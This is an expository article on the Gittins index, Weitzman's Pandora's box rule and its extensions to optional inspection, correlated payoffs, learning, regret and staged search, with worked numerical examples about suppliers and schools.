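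The statistician John Gittins solved the general problem in the 1970s. His solution compares each arm with a second one that pays a known, fixed amount at every pull. The arm's Gittins index is the fixed amount at which a gambler with only these two arms does not mind which she pulls first. Gittins proved that, in the general problem, the gambler should always pull the arm with the highest index.

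The problem had a reputation for being impossible. Weber repeats a story from the statistician Peter Whittle about a well-known colleague who was asked what he would say if someone had solved it. The colleague answered that it was not the kind of problem that could be solved.

*Multi-Armed Bandits and the Gittins Index* (Kleinberg, 2017) derives the index of an arm that pays either *M* at every pull, with probability *p*, or nothing at every pull. With discount factor β, the index is pM/(1 − (1 − p)β). Suppose partner B offered a monthly contract instead of a single deal, with a one-quarter chance of paying 12 every month and otherwise paying nothing. With β = 0.9, its index would be about 9.2 a month, although its expected value is 3 a month.

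Suppose the company could have a sure 9 a month from someone else, which is worth 90 in total. If it tries B for a month first, it gets a total worth 120 when B is good. When B is bad, it earns nothing that month and then takes the sure 9, for a total worth 81. The average is 90.75, which is more than 90, so the company should try B.

### Why Weitzman's index is a special case

Weber turns Pandora's problem into a bandit by treating each box as an arm. The first pull costs *c* and reveals the payoff *X*. Every later pull pays (1 − β)*X*, so Pandora collects the payoff in instalments, which are worth *X* in total if she pulls the arm forever.

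Once she starts collecting from an open box, she learns nothing new, so she has no reason to switch. Pulling the same arm forever is therefore the same as stopping the search and taking that box. If *z* is the total value of the fixed arm at the point of indifference, the index of a closed box satisfies

z = βE[max(X, z)] − c,

which is Weitzman's equation for a box that takes one period to inspect. The index of an open box is simply its payoff. Pandora's rule for choosing the next box and her rule for stopping then become a single instruction, which is to pull the arm with the highest index. Weitzman reached his index without citing Gittins.

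In Weber's proof of the general theorem, the gambler pays a fee for each pull. An arm's fee starts at its index, which is the most she would willingly pay. If bad news lowers the index below the current fee, the fee drops to the new index, so that it is just worth continuing. If good news raises the index, the fee stays the same. The fee is therefore always the lowest index the arm has had so far.

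With these fees, the gambler can at best break even, so her expected rewards cannot exceed the fees she pays. After discounting, she pays the most if she pays the highest fees first. Suppose one arm's fees would run 10, 10, 9, 5 and another's 20, 15, 7, 4. If she always pulls the arm with the higher fee, she pays 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 4. The index rule produces this order, and it breaks even because she never leaves an arm while its index is above its fee. So no other rule can earn more.

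Weitzman's proof compares two orders of opening the boxes, a method mathematicians call an interchange argument. *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) showed that the general theorem does not need one. In Weber's argument, the fee for one of Pandora's boxes is *z* when she opens it and min(X, z) from then on. The capped value is the fee after opening, and the accounting proof is Weber's argument applied to arms that reveal information only once.

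He also proved that an extra option is worth less the more options the gambler already has. The same is true of the three partners, where A is worth 5.5 alone, adds 4.125 to a search that includes B, and adds 1.14 to one that includes B and C.

### Why one box's number can order them all

A box's index does not depend on the other boxes, so it is surprising that it can determine which box to open first. Scully and Terenin's proof, based on one by Whittle, helps explain why. For any box with payoff X and index z, let *M* be the highest capped value among the other boxes and the fallback. The expected value of the best search is then E[max(min(X, z), M)].

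If *M* were known, this would be the value of a problem with one closed box and a sure payoff of *M*. Pandora should open the box when *M* is below *z* and take *M* when it is above *z*. So for a decision about one box, the rest of the problem is equivalent to a single sure payoff whose size she does not know yet.

She does not need to know *M* to decide whether to open the box with the highest index. No capped value is higher than its own box's index, so *M* can be above *z* only if her fallback or best payoff so far is, and in that case she should stop. Otherwise, she is right to open this box first however the others turn out. With partner B, *M* is at most 7, below B's index of 8. With partner A, *M* is above 6 in 55 per cent of cases, and in each of those the company would have done better to leave A closed.

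Kleinberg gives another way to understand the result. He shows that Gittins's theorem is equivalent to a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the best arm to pull from a set remains the best after some of the other arms are removed.

We can derive the index rule from the property by adding a sure arm that pays an amount between the two highest indices. In a direct comparison, the sure arm beats every arm except the one with the highest index, which beats it. If any other original arm were the best first choice from the enlarged set, it would also be the best choice if only it and the sure arm were available, but it loses to the sure arm. The sure arm can't be the best choice either, because it loses to the top arm. So the arm with the highest index is the best first choice, and it remains so when the sure arm is removed.

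Kleinberg remarked in 2017 that nobody had found a direct proof of this property, although it sounds obvious. The property can fail if the problem changes slightly. When the company could check at most two of the three partners, its best first check was C. Without A, only two partners would be left, so the limit would no longer matter and the company should start with B. Removing A changes the choice between B and C, so with a limit on the number of checks, no number worked out from each partner alone can always give the right order.

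## What if a partner can be accepted without being checked?

Pandora's rule assumes that the searcher must inspect a box before taking it, but when the boxes are partners, the searcher can often accept one without inspection. An employer can hire someone without an interview, a buyer can sign with a supplier without an audit, and a negotiating agent can send an offer without first asking its user about it. The searcher then saves the inspection cost but knows only what the box is worth on average. Economists call this version of the problem optional or nonobligatory inspection. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval 2017) showed that the option to skip inspection can change both the order in which the searcher should open the boxes and when she should stop.

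### The backup value

Suppose Pandora has one closed box and a sure payoff of *u*. She can now take the box unseen, which is worth E[X] on average. Or she can inspect it and keep the better of the two, which is worth E[max(X, u)] − c. The two choices are equally good when

E[X] = E[max(X, u)] − c,

and moving E[X] to the other side gives

c = E[max(0, u − X)].

The solution *u* is the box's backup value. The right-hand side is the average amount she would lose by taking the box unseen and finding it worth less than her sure payoff. This amount is zero when *u* is below the box's worst payoff and rises without limit as *u* increases past it, so with a positive cost there is exactly one solution.

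An earlier draft of the same paper, Doval (2014), explained the index and the backup value as guards against two mistakes. If the sure payoff is above the box's average, Pandora risks rejecting a box worth more, and if it is below, she risks accepting a box worth less. An inspection is worth its cost only if the relevant mistake is likely or large enough.

Doval's main example is a student who has offers from several schools and can attend a visit day at each. School A would be worth 1, 2 or 5 to the student, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and a visit costs 0.25. Only the payoff of 5 is above a high alternative, so the index solves 0.25 × (5 − z) = 0.25, which gives 4. Only the payoff of 1 is below a low alternative, so the backup value solves 0.25 × (u − 1) = 0.25, which gives 2.

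| The student's alternative | Keep the alternative | Accept A unseen | Visit A, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | **2.5** | 2.375 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | **3.25** |
| 4.5 | **4.5** | 2.5 | 4.375 |

The student should accept A unseen if the alternative is worth less than 2, visit if it is worth between 2 and 4, and ignore A if it is worth more than 4. In the original model, the student would have to pay for a visit even if the alternative were worth 0, when nothing the student learned there could change the decision. *Pricing Pandora's Boxes* (2026) gives a similar example with a buyer who has found nothing so far.

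A visit to A adds the most, 0.625 before its cost, when the alternative is 2.5, A's own average. If a visit cost more than 0.625, it would never be worthwhile, and A's index would be lower than its backup value. Doval proved that Pandora can treat any such box as a sure payoff equal to its average.

Partner A, one of the company's three possible partners, is worth 5 or 7 and costs 0.5 to check. Its average, index and backup value are all 6, which makes it a borderline case. Checking A is never worth more than it costs, so the company can treat A as a sure 6. The best plan is to check B, then C, and to sign with A without checking it if neither is worth more than 6. This plan is worth 6.763, compared with 6.556 when the company has to check A before signing.

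### Why index order can fail

In that example the company still checks B and C in index order. Doval's student also has offers from two other schools, and in that case visiting schools in index order is no longer optimal. Each visit costs 0.25, and attending no school is worth 0.

| School | Possible payoffs | Average | Index | Backup value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 | 2.5 | 4 | 2 |
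| B | 0 or 3, equal chances | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0, 1.5 or 10, with probabilities 2/3, 17/60 and 1/20 | 0.925 | 5 | 0.375 |

Suppose only A and B have made offers. The student should visit B first, even though A has both the higher index, which puts it first under Pandora's rule, and the higher backup value, which makes it the better school to accept unseen.

If B turns out to be worth 0, the student accepts A without a visit, since A is worth at least 1. If B is worth 3, the student visits A and takes the better school. This plan, which starts with B, is worth 2.625, compared with 2.5625 for starting with A and 2.5 for accepting A immediately.

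The student ends up at the better school whichever one comes first, so the order affects only the cost of the visits. A student who starts with A can skip the visit to B when A is worth 5, which happens one time in four. A student who starts with B can accept A without a visit when B is worth 0, which happens half the time. Under obligatory inspection, the student has to visit A before accepting it, so starting with B doesn't save that visit.

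With all three offers, the student should visit C first and stop if it is worth 10. If C is worth 0, the problem is the same as before, so the student visits B next. If C is worth 1.5, Doval has the student visit A next, although visiting B next is equally good, and both orders are worth 2.625. If C's middle payoff were 1.8 instead of 1.5, visiting A next would be strictly better, at 2.6625 against 2.625. The higher payoff from C helps a student who visits A and finds it is worth only 1, but not one who visits B, finds 0 and accepts A unseen. So the student can't settle the best order for A and B before visiting C.

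Scully and Terenin attribute the difficulty to Pandora having two choices for a closed box. In the original problem she can only open it, so one number is enough to measure how urgent that is. Here she can also take it unopened. For school A, the better choice changes when the value of the alternative passes 2, and a number calculated from A alone cannot take the alternative into account.

Ranking partners by both the index and the backup value can also give the wrong order. In an example adapted from Doval, each check costs 1. The first of two partners is worth 0, 2 or 10 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the second is worth the same amounts with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The second partner has an index of 8 and a backup value of 2.8, both lower than the first partner's. The company should still check the second partner first, because the company's expected payoff is then 7.70,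 compared with 7.62 if it starts with the first.

Suppose instead that the second partner is worth 9 with probability 14/19 and nothing otherwise, and that checking it costs 14/19, or about 0.74. Its index and backup value are still 8 and 2.8. But the company should now start with the first partner, because doing so is worth 7.99, while starting with the second is worth 7.84.

### When a simple plan survives

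Doval found several conditions under which the best plan is still easy to state. The most useful one in practice is that Pandora's best payoff so far is at least as high as the backup value of every closed box. She then gains nothing from being able to take a box unseen, and Pandora's rule is optimal from then on. A company with a good present supplier can therefore often ignore the option of accepting another one unchecked. The company above checks B and C in index order for the same reason, because their backup values are about 1.3 and 3, well below the 6 it can get from A.

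Pandora's rule also remains optimal, except at the last box, if boxes with higher indices have lower backup values. The best box to inspect is then the worst one to take unseen, so she loses nothing by opening it. This happens, for example, when all inspections cost the same and the boxes have the same average payoff but differ in how widely their payoffs spread around it. She opens the boxes in index order, and when only one is left, she takes it unseen if the best payoff she has found is below its backup value.

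Partners B and C meet this condition even though their costs differ. If they were the only candidates, the company would check B and, if B failed, sign with C without checking it. This plan is worth 5.75, compared with 5.41 if the company had to check a partner before signing.

A similar result holds for boxes with equal costs whose payoff distributions have the same symmetric shape but different averages. Each box's index is then as far above its average as its backup value is below it. Index order works as long as no two averages differ by more than that distance.

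Doval also solved the case in which all boxes have the same low payoff and the same inspection cost but may differ in their high payoff and their chance of yielding it. The best plan may then depart from index order. Suppose each check costs 1, one partner is worth 7 with probability 0.75, another is worth 8 with probability 0.4, and each is otherwise worth nothing. The first has the higher index, 5.67 against 5.5, but the company should check the second and, if it is worth nothing, sign with the first unseen. This plan is worth 5.35 on average, compared with 5.25 for signing with the first unseen right away and 5.05 for starting with a check of the first. If the company checked the first partner and found 7, it would stop and never learn whether the second was worth 8.

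With more than two boxes of this kind, the plan can depend on the value of the rest of the search, which the searcher has to calculate. Doval showed that this calculation takes at most four numbers per box, far fewer than working backwards through every set of closed boxes would require.

### How much a simple plan can lose

A searcher whose boxes meet none of these conditions can still use a simple plan with a limited loss. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Kleinberg, 2019) begins with two crude plans: following Pandora's rule as if inspection were obligatory, and taking the box with the highest average payoff without inspecting any. If no payoff is negative, the better of the two has an expected payoff at least half that of the best possible plan.

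The best plan's value is the sum of what it earns from boxes it has inspected, minus all inspection costs, and what it earns from boxes it takes without inspection. Pandora's rule earns at least the first part, because it is the best plan that takes only inspected boxes. Taking the box with the highest average payoff, without inspecting any, earns at least the second part. Together these two plans earn at least as much as the best plan, so the better of them earns at least half the best plan's value.

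Beyhaghi and Kleinberg then studied a wider class, which they called committing policies. Before opening anything, Pandora decides which boxes she will never inspect and which she will never take without inspecting. She also fixes the order of inspection, so the results affect only when she stops.

The best committing policy is easy to find because she never needs to reserve more than one box to take unseen. If she reserved two, she would always prefer the one with the higher average. For each box she could reserve, she treats it as a sure payoff equal to its average and applies Pandora's rule to the rest. With twenty suppliers, she has 21 plans to compare, including the one with no reserved box, and can calculate the worth of each from the capped values. For the three partners, the best committing policy reserves A and is the best plan of any kind. For schools A and B, the best committing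 policy is Pandora's rule, which earns 2.5625 out of a possible 2.625.

Beyhaghi and Kleinberg proved that the best committing policy always earns at least 63 per cent of the optimum, and at least 80 per cent when there are two boxes. They thought the 80 per cent bound might hold for any number of boxes. Guha, Munagala and Sarkar had already proved this in *Information Acquisition and Exploitation in Multichannel Wireless Networks* (2008), for a radio that can test several channels before transmitting on one. Economists and most computer scientists working on Pandora's problem did not know of this result.

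Guha and colleagues first showed that some optimal plan has only one box that it would take unseen, whatever happens during the search. Call this box the reserve, and let μ be its average payoff, *c* its inspection cost and α the chance that this plan takes it unseen. Let OPT be the value of the optimal plan and *V* the value of the best committing policy.

Change the optimal plan so that Pandora always inspects the reserve before taking it. This costs an extra *c* with probability α. The changed plan obeys obligatory inspection, so Pandora's rule does at least as well, and

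V ≥ OPT − αc.

Now change the optimal plan in another way, so that she never inspects the reserve. Where she would have done so, she makes up a result at random, using the known odds, and carries on as if it were real, but doesn't take the reserve because of it. Each time, she saves *c* and loses at most μ on average. This happens with probability at most 1 − α, so

V ≥ OPT − (1 − α)(μ − c).

Multiplying the first inequality by 1 − α and the second by α, then adding them, gives V ≥ OPT − α(1 − α)μ. Taking the reserve at once is a committing policy, so μ is at most V, and α(1 − α) is at most one quarter. Therefore OPT is at most 1.25V, so V is at least 80 per cent of OPT.

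An example from Beyhaghi and Kleinberg shows that no better guarantee is possible for committing policies. One supplier is worth 0 or 1 with equal chances, and checking it is free. Another is worth 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, and checking it costs 0.495. The company should check the first supplier. If it is worth 0, the company should sign with the second unseen, for an average of 1. If it is worth 1, the company should check the second, because it can still sign with the first if the second is worth nothing. This gives an average of 1.495. The whole plan averages 1.2475, but every committing policy averages at most 1, because the company has to decide in advance whether to check the second supplier.

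Losses this large seem to be rare. Guha and colleagues reported few cases in which the best committing policy fell short of the optimum, and in the one they printed, the loss was only 0.1 per cent.

### Why the best plan is hard to compute

Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, and, independently, Beyhaghi and Cai (2022), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, showed that Pandora has a best plan in which she changes her order at most once. She starts with an ordered list of boxes and a threshold for each box except the last. She opens the boxes before the last one by one. If one pays at least its threshold, she keeps that payoff as her fallback and follows Pandora's rule for all the boxes still closed. If none does, she takes the last box on the list without opening it.

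For the three schools the list is C, B, A. C's threshold is 1.5, so the two orders tie when C is worth that much. The student goes on to B if C is worth less, and switches to index order and visits A if it is worth more.

The hard part is finding the right list. Fu and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it exactly would give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known. One of these is the partition problem of deciding whether a set of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

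Fu and colleagues' proof turns any partition problem into a search problem. Each number becomes a box that pays 0, ½ or 1, and they add two more boxes. One has a high index and a high inspection cost, so Pandora wants to save it to take unseen, unless she finds a ½, in which case she wants to inspect it immediately. The other divides the remaining boxes into those that come before it in the best order and those that come after. The odds and costs are chosen so that the best order makes these two groups as equal as possible. Anyone who could find the best order quickly could therefore solve the partition problem quickly.

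The proof depends on the middle payoff. If every box is worth either nothing or the same amount *R*, Guha and colleagues' method finds the best plan quickly. It considers each box in turn as the reserve. For each choice, the plan is to inspect the other boxes that are worth checking, in order of their chance of success per unit of cost, and to take the reserve unchecked if they all fail.

Fu and colleagues, and Beyhaghi and Cai, also found an approximation scheme. The searcher chooses how much of the optimal value she is willing to lose, say 1 per cent, and the scheme finds a plan that loses no more. For any fixed loss, the computing time grows only as a power of the number of boxes, but it can rise steeply as the permitted loss shrinks. The scheme is also much more complicated than comparing 21 committing policies. Fu and colleagues' version rounds the best payoff so far to a small number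 of levels. While that level stays the same, the order of inspections hardly matters, so the method can compare plans made of a few large blocks of inspections instead of every possible sequence.

### Lowest prices and several partners

Researchers have since looked for simple plans in related problems. Scully and Doval (2024), in *Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection*, studied a buyer who must buy from someone and wants to minimize the price plus the cost of inspections. In their method, the buyer tosses a weighted coin for each seller to decide whether to require an inspection before buying from that seller or to rule one out. The weight depends only on the odds of that seller's possible prices and the cost of inspecting it. After the tosses, the buyer follows Pandora's rule.

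Suppose each seller's price is equally likely to be 50 or 100, and it costs 10 to find out which. The buyer should commit to inspecting each seller with probability about 0.35. The expected total of price and inspection costs is then at most 4.7 per cent above the lowest possible. For any prices and inspection costs, a suitable choice of probabilities keeps the expected total at most a third above the lowest possible.

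When the aim is a high payoff, the method's guarantee falls to half of the optimum, which the two crude plans already achieve. Scully and Doval attribute this to long shots, because a box's index can be far larger than its average payoff and inspection cost. When the aim is a low price, the corresponding figure can never be lower than the cost of inspection.

Their work also gives an upper limit on what any plan can earn, which offers a quick way to judge a simple plan. For each box whose index is above its backup value, any payoff below the backup value is raised to that value, and any payoff above the index is lowered to the index. The limit is the average of the highest adjusted payoff. For schools A and B it is 2.6875. Pandora's rule earns 2.5625, so the student knows, without searching for the best plan, that the rule earns at least 95 per cent of what the best plan would. The limit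 can be higher than any plan can earn, because it includes both the benefit of visiting a school and the benefit of accepting it unseen.

Choosing several partners is harder, as when a company wants up to five suppliers or at most one from each region. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg had shown that a committing policy can still earn 63 per cent of the optimum in such cases, but finding it meant comparing an exponential number of policies, and the best guarantee from a fast method was 50 per cent. *Combinatorial Selection with Costly Information* (Chawla, Christou and colleagues, 2024) raised the guarantee for fast methods to 58 per cent by building on Scully and Doval's approach. *Combinatorial Markov Search* (2025) extended Fu and colleagues' hardness proof to show that exact solutions are also hard to find in a more general search problem.

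## Which other conditions does the rule need, and what replaces it when they fail?

Real searches can depart from the model in ways other than optional inspection. Weitzman listed about ten, including payoffs that are related to each other, checking several options at once, being unable to return to an earlier option, and payoffs that arrive during the search. He warned that the rule's optimality "depends more crucially than might be supposed" on his assumptions, though he still expected the rule to give a useful rough ranking. Some of these departures make the rule fail badly, while others change only how the searcher calculates the index.

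### When one partner is news about another

Suppose two suppliers buy their steel from the same mill. Each charges 60 if the mill is running and 100 if it is not, and the two cases are equally likely. Checking a supplier's price costs 10. For a buyer seeking a low price, a supplier's index is the price in hand at which checking that supplier is just worthwhile. She checks the supplier with the lowest index first and stops when her best price is below every remaining index. Taken alone, each supplier has an index of 60 + 10/0.5 = 80.

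If the first supplier charges 100, Pandora's rule has the buyer inspect the second, because the second supplier's index of 80 is below 100. But the second supplier must also charge 100, so the inspection wastes 10. Including inspections, a buyer who follows the rule pays 95 on average, while one who always stops after the first supplier pays 90.

In that example, the buyer only has to update the odds. A harder problem arises when a check is worth paying for only because of what it reveals about other options. Suppose the company needs a licence that only one of two factories, North and South, holds, and each is equally likely to hold it. The licensed factory is worth 10 and the other nothing, and checking either costs 4. A small workshop operates under North's licence, so it is worth 1 if North has the licence and nothing otherwise. Checking the workshop costs 0.5.

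Each factory has an index of 2 and the workshop has an index of 0, so under the rule the company starts with a factory, and that plan is worth 4. The company should instead start with the workshop, although it would never sign with it, because checking it costs 0.5 and shows which factory to check. That plan is worth 5.5.

Both proofs of the rule need independent payoffs, but here the company learns from the workshop's result which factory is good. The highest capped value in this example is always 2, so the formula would give an upper limit of 2, yet even the rule does better.

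Weitzman guessed that, other things being equal, a searcher should favour boxes whose payoffs are closely related to the others, but he saw no simple way to turn this into a rule. *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2021) shows why this is difficult. It proves that minimizing price plus inspection costs is nearly equivalent to a well-known decision-tree problem: identifying which of *m* possible scenarios is true with as few tests as possible. The best known fast methods for either problem can exceed the optimum by a factor that grows roughly with the logarithm of *m*. Nobody knows whether a fast method can keep that factor below a fixed number.

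A simpler approach is to keep Pandora's rule and recalculate the indices after every check. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Gergatsouli and Tzamos, 2023) studies two versions of this for a buyer who wants a low price. In the first, the buyer updates the odds using only the fact that she has not stopped yet, and her total cost is at most 4.428 times that of the best plan that fixes its order in advance. In the second, she uses the exact price she found, and the factor is 5.828. Both factors are upper bounds, so the higher one does not mean that using more information makes her worse off.

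These guarantees are loose, but a factor of 4 is the best possible in the special case where each seller is either acceptable or unacceptable. They also apply only when the aim is a low price. Beyhaghi and Cai report that when the aim is a high payoff, no fast method can guarantee any fixed share of what the best fixed-order plan earns, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

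The problem is easier if the suppliers' payoffs are related only through a few scenarios, such as a boom or a shortage. Once the company knows the scenario, the payoffs are independent again and it can follow Pandora's rule with the odds for that scenario. Chawla and colleagues give a method for this case that keeps the company's cost within a fixed factor of the lowest possible, provided that each supplier's odds in any two scenarios are either the same or clearly different. The method's computing time rises steeply with the number of scenarios.

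### Learning the odds during the search

A company that is new to a market may not know how good its suppliers tend to be, so when it checks one, it also learns about others of the same kind. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, found a large class of such problems in which the rule still holds. His boxes come in types, and the result from one box changes the searcher's beliefs about other boxes of that type but not about boxes of other types.

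In Adam's example, recast here with suppliers, domestic firms succeed half the time and foreign firms 30 per cent of the time. A success is worth 1 and a check costs 0.1, so the indices are 0.8 and 0.67. A company that knew these odds would check every domestic firm before any foreign one. Adam's searcher starts with these estimates but is unsure of them, and she lowers her estimate for a type each time a firm of that type fails.

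| Failures so far (domestic, foreign) | Domestic index | Foreign index | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0.67 | Domestic |
| 1, 0 | 0.6 | 0.67 | Foreign |
| 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.33 | Domestic |
| 2, 1 | 0.4 | 0.33 | Domestic |
| 3, 1 | 0.2 | 0.33 | Foreign |
| 3, 2 | 0.2 | 0 | Domestic |
| 4, 2 | 0 | 0 | Stop |

She switches back and forth between the types, and after six failures she gives up even if there are firms left.

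This plan is optimal only if, after each result, the type's new index is no higher than the larger of its old index and the payoff just found. The condition would fail if finding a supplier worth 5 convinced the company that its neighbours were worth 20, because the company might then do better by checking an unpromising region just to learn about the region. Several standard ways of learning meet the condition, including the usual Bayesian one for payoffs with a fixed list of possible values.

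The condition works because it turns each type into a pile of boxes whose indices fall from top to bottom, so the company needs to know only the top index in each pile. Adam draws a surprising conclusion from this about a searcher who faces one blue box and many orange ones, all with the same index. It makes no difference which colour the searcher opens first, even though opening an orange box also reveals something about the other orange boxes.

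The rule can also fail when one firm's value gives information about another's. In an example adapted from Adam, a company has a fallback worth 5 and each check costs 1. The first firm is worth 0, 5 or 10 and the second is worth 0, 6 or 9.5, each with equal probability, so their indices are 7 and 6.5. Suppose the second firm is worth 9.5 exactly when the first is worth 10. Whichever firm the company checks first, a second check is not worth its cost once the company sees the result. The company should therefore check only the second firm, despite its lower index, because this gives an average payoff of 5.83 after the cost of the check, compared with 5.67 from checking only the first.

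### Learning the odds over many searches

A purchasing department that runs a new search every month can learn from earlier searches. *Contextual Pandora's Box* (Atsidakou, Caramanis and colleagues, 2022) studies a buyer who sees some features of each seller, such as its size or the type of product, but never learns how likely each of its possible prices is. She tries to predict each seller's index directly from those features, which is easier than predicting the probabilities because the rule needs only one number for each seller.

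The index equation makes it possible to learn that number from prices. For a predicted index *z* and an observed price, the method uses a penalty with slope

max(0, z − price) − c.

The average slope is zero when *z* satisfies the index equation, so the average penalty is lowest at the true index. If the price is more than *c* below the prediction, the prediction was probably too high and the buyer should lower it, which moves similar sellers forward in the order. Otherwise she should raise it.

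The buyer's average loss per search, compared with a buyer who knew every index, shrinks towards zero as she completes more searches, even if she sees prices only from the sellers she checked. This requires the features to be enough to predict the index. If they are unrelated to it, the problem becomes intractable.

Beyhaghi and Cai report that when the odds stay the same and the company has past data on every supplier, the amount of data it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of suppliers. To halve the loss it is willing to accept, the company needs about four times as much data.

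### Searching without any odds

A company with no past data may be unwilling to assign probabilities to its candidates' payoffs. *Pandora's Box Reopened* studies a searcher who wants to limit her worst possible regret, which is how much less she ends up with than if she had known the contents of every box from the start.

Suppose a partner is worth either 12 or nothing and a check costs 1. If the company checks and finds nothing, its regret is 1. If it does not check and the partner was worth 12, its regret is 11. If it checks with probability 11/12, its average regret is 11/12 in either case, and no other plan has a lower worst-case average regret.

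With several partners, the worst case always has at most one good partner. Additional good partners could only help the searcher, while someone who knew every payoff would go straight to the good one that costs least to check anyway. The searcher therefore has to guard against checking the wrong partners. If every check costs the same, her best plan is either to check nobody or to check partners in random order until she finds a good one.

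| Number of candidates | Chance that the company starts searching |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 22 | 49% |
| 24 or more | 0% |

With a payoff of 12 and a cost of 1 per check, finding the only good candidate among 24 takes 12.5 checks on average, which cost more than the payoff. A searcher who knows the odds can ignore extra candidates, so adding them never makes her worse off.

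If the costs differ, the company checks the cheapest candidates first, in blocks of similar cost. At each block, it either stops or checks the whole block in random order. The company therefore still searches in index order, but the stopping rule no longer applies, because each failure makes it more likely that the good partner is among the rest. This plan suits a company that knows nothing. A company that could rule out the worst case, for example because it knew that several candidates were good, would stop too early if it followed this plan.

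### When every partner pays something

Pandora collects only one payoff, when she stops searching, but a company that places a trial order with each supplier may profit from the trials too. Weitzman saw that payoffs during the search could change the best search order, because it might be best to start with a cheap, safe option that pays modestly while the search goes on. Olszewski and Weber (2015), in *A more general Pandora's rule?*, use the example of a student who benefits from every course she takes while looking for a major.

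Under mild conditions, only one way of adding up the payoffs leaves an index rule optimal for all possible costs and odds. The searcher must get the value of the best box, plus an amount from each other opened box that depends only on that box's own payoff. We can prove that the rule works in this case by turning each box into a bandit arm with three pulls. The first costs *c* and reveals the payoff, the second pays the amount the box gives even when it isn't the best, and the third pays the rest of its value and ends the game.

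In the three-partner example, suppose the company keeps a tenth of the value of any deal it tries but does not sign. A trial with A then brings in 0.6 on average and costs 0.5, and a trial with C brings in 0.5 and costs 0.45. Both trials earn more than they cost, so the company should try A and C whatever else it finds. A trial with B brings in 0.3 and costs 1, so the company should leave B until last, although B came first without the trial earnings. It should skip B if C turns out to be worth more than B's index of 8.9.

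An index rule can still be optimal for particular boxes when payoffs combine in some other way. Suppose the company wants several qualified suppliers. The first is worth 10, the second adds 4 and the third adds 1. Each candidate either qualifies or does not. Olszewski and Weber show that the company should check candidates in order of cost divided by the chance of success, starting with the lowest, and stop when that ratio is at least as large as what another qualified supplier would add. After finding one, it would check a candidate with a ratio of 3 but not one with a ratio of 5. The rule works here because the results never change the order of the remaining candidates.

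### Repeated dealings

A company may also deal with the same partners repeatedly, earning money while it learns about them. This is a bandit problem, and the Gittins index replaces Weitzman's. Olszewski and Weber note that the Gittins index needs an unlimited horizon, a constant discount rate and only one active partner at a time, and that it doesn't extend to problems with switching costs. Changing suppliers usually costs money, so the index is at best an approximation there.

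In *Selecting partners*, Banerjee and Sen study a simpler problem, in which a software agent already knows each partner's payoff probabilities and must choose one partner for a fixed number of dealings. In their example, the first partner pays 10 with probability 0.7 and 20 with probability 0.3. The second pays 1,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 4. The second has the higher average payoff, 13.96 against 13, but the first pays more in 99% of single dealings. Banerjee and Sen recommend the partner that is more likely to pay more in total over those dealings.

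That recommendation switches back and forth as the number of dealings grows. For up to 68 dealings, the steady partner is more likely to give the higher total. From then until about 110, the jackpot partner is, because it has probably paid out once. After that, one jackpot is no longer enough, and the steady partner is again more likely to come out ahead until the number approaches 170. Banerjee and Sen found similar bands in their simulations. But the jackpot partner has the higher average total for any number of dealings, so a risk-neutral company should always choose it. Banerjee and Sen's method suits someone who cares more about picking the partner that comes out ahead than about how much they receive.

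They describe the case where the agent does not know the odds as harder and similar to a bandit problem, and leave it open.

### Inspection in stages

Companies usually learn about a partner in stages, perhaps with a call, then a visit, then a trial. An index rule is still optimal in this case, provided that the company finishes every stage before it signs.

Suppose a call to partner B costs 0.2 and a visit costs 0.8, for the same total of 1 as before. The call goes well half the time. B's chance of being worth 12 is 0.4 after a good call and 0.1 after a bad one, so before the call it is still 0.25. The company calculates the indices backwards, starting with the visit. The index is 12 − 0.8/0.4 = 10 after a good call and 12 − 0.8/0.1 = 4 after a bad one.

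To find the index before the call, the company replaces B's payoff with its capped value at the next stage. That value is 10 if the call goes well and B is good, which happens one time in five. The index z solves 0.2 × (10 − z) = 0.2, so it is 9, compared with 8 when the company had to pay for the whole inspection at once. Splitting the inspection raises the index because the company can often save the cost of the visit.

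After a good call, the company visits B. After a bad one, it moves to C and A, whose indices are 7 and 6. It would then visit B only if nothing else was worth more than 4, which never happens because A is worth at least 5.

Gupta and colleagues extended this approach to a company that wants several partners. An index rule is still optimal if the company can choose, for example, at most five suppliers in total or at most one from each region. If the company has to match suppliers with plants, it can guarantee at least half the optimal value. They also adapted the method so that small errors in the estimated odds cause only small losses.

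*Nested Search* (Zhang, 2026) combines search in stages with related payoffs. The boxes are at the ends of a tree's branches, and boxes on the same branch share their early stages. A house buyer looks at a neighbourhood, then a street, then a house, and what she learns about the neighbourhood applies to every house in it. Each point on the tree has an index, which the buyer calculates from the highest capped value among the points directly below it.

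For example, suppose a company can pay 1 to learn whether a country's rules allow it to buy there, and the chance that they do is one half. The country has two suppliers, each worth 10 with probability one half and otherwise nothing, and checking each costs 1. Each supplier's index is 8. The chance that the country is open and at least one supplier is good is 0.375, so the country's index solves 0.375 × (8 − z) = 1, which gives about 5.3. With only one supplier the index would be 4, so having more candidates makes a country worth looking into earlier.

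Zhang proved that following these indices is optimal, using a version of the accounting proof. The result holds only if payoffs are linked solely through the shared stages and the searcher completes those stages first. The two factories and the workshop do not meet these conditions, because the company cannot look up the licence itself before checking any of the firms.

If the company can sign after any stage, the problem resembles the one with optional inspection. Beyhaghi and Cai describe work by Ke and Villas-Boas on searchers who learn gradually and can accept at any time. In that work, the best plan can be complicated even with two boxes and a sure payoff.

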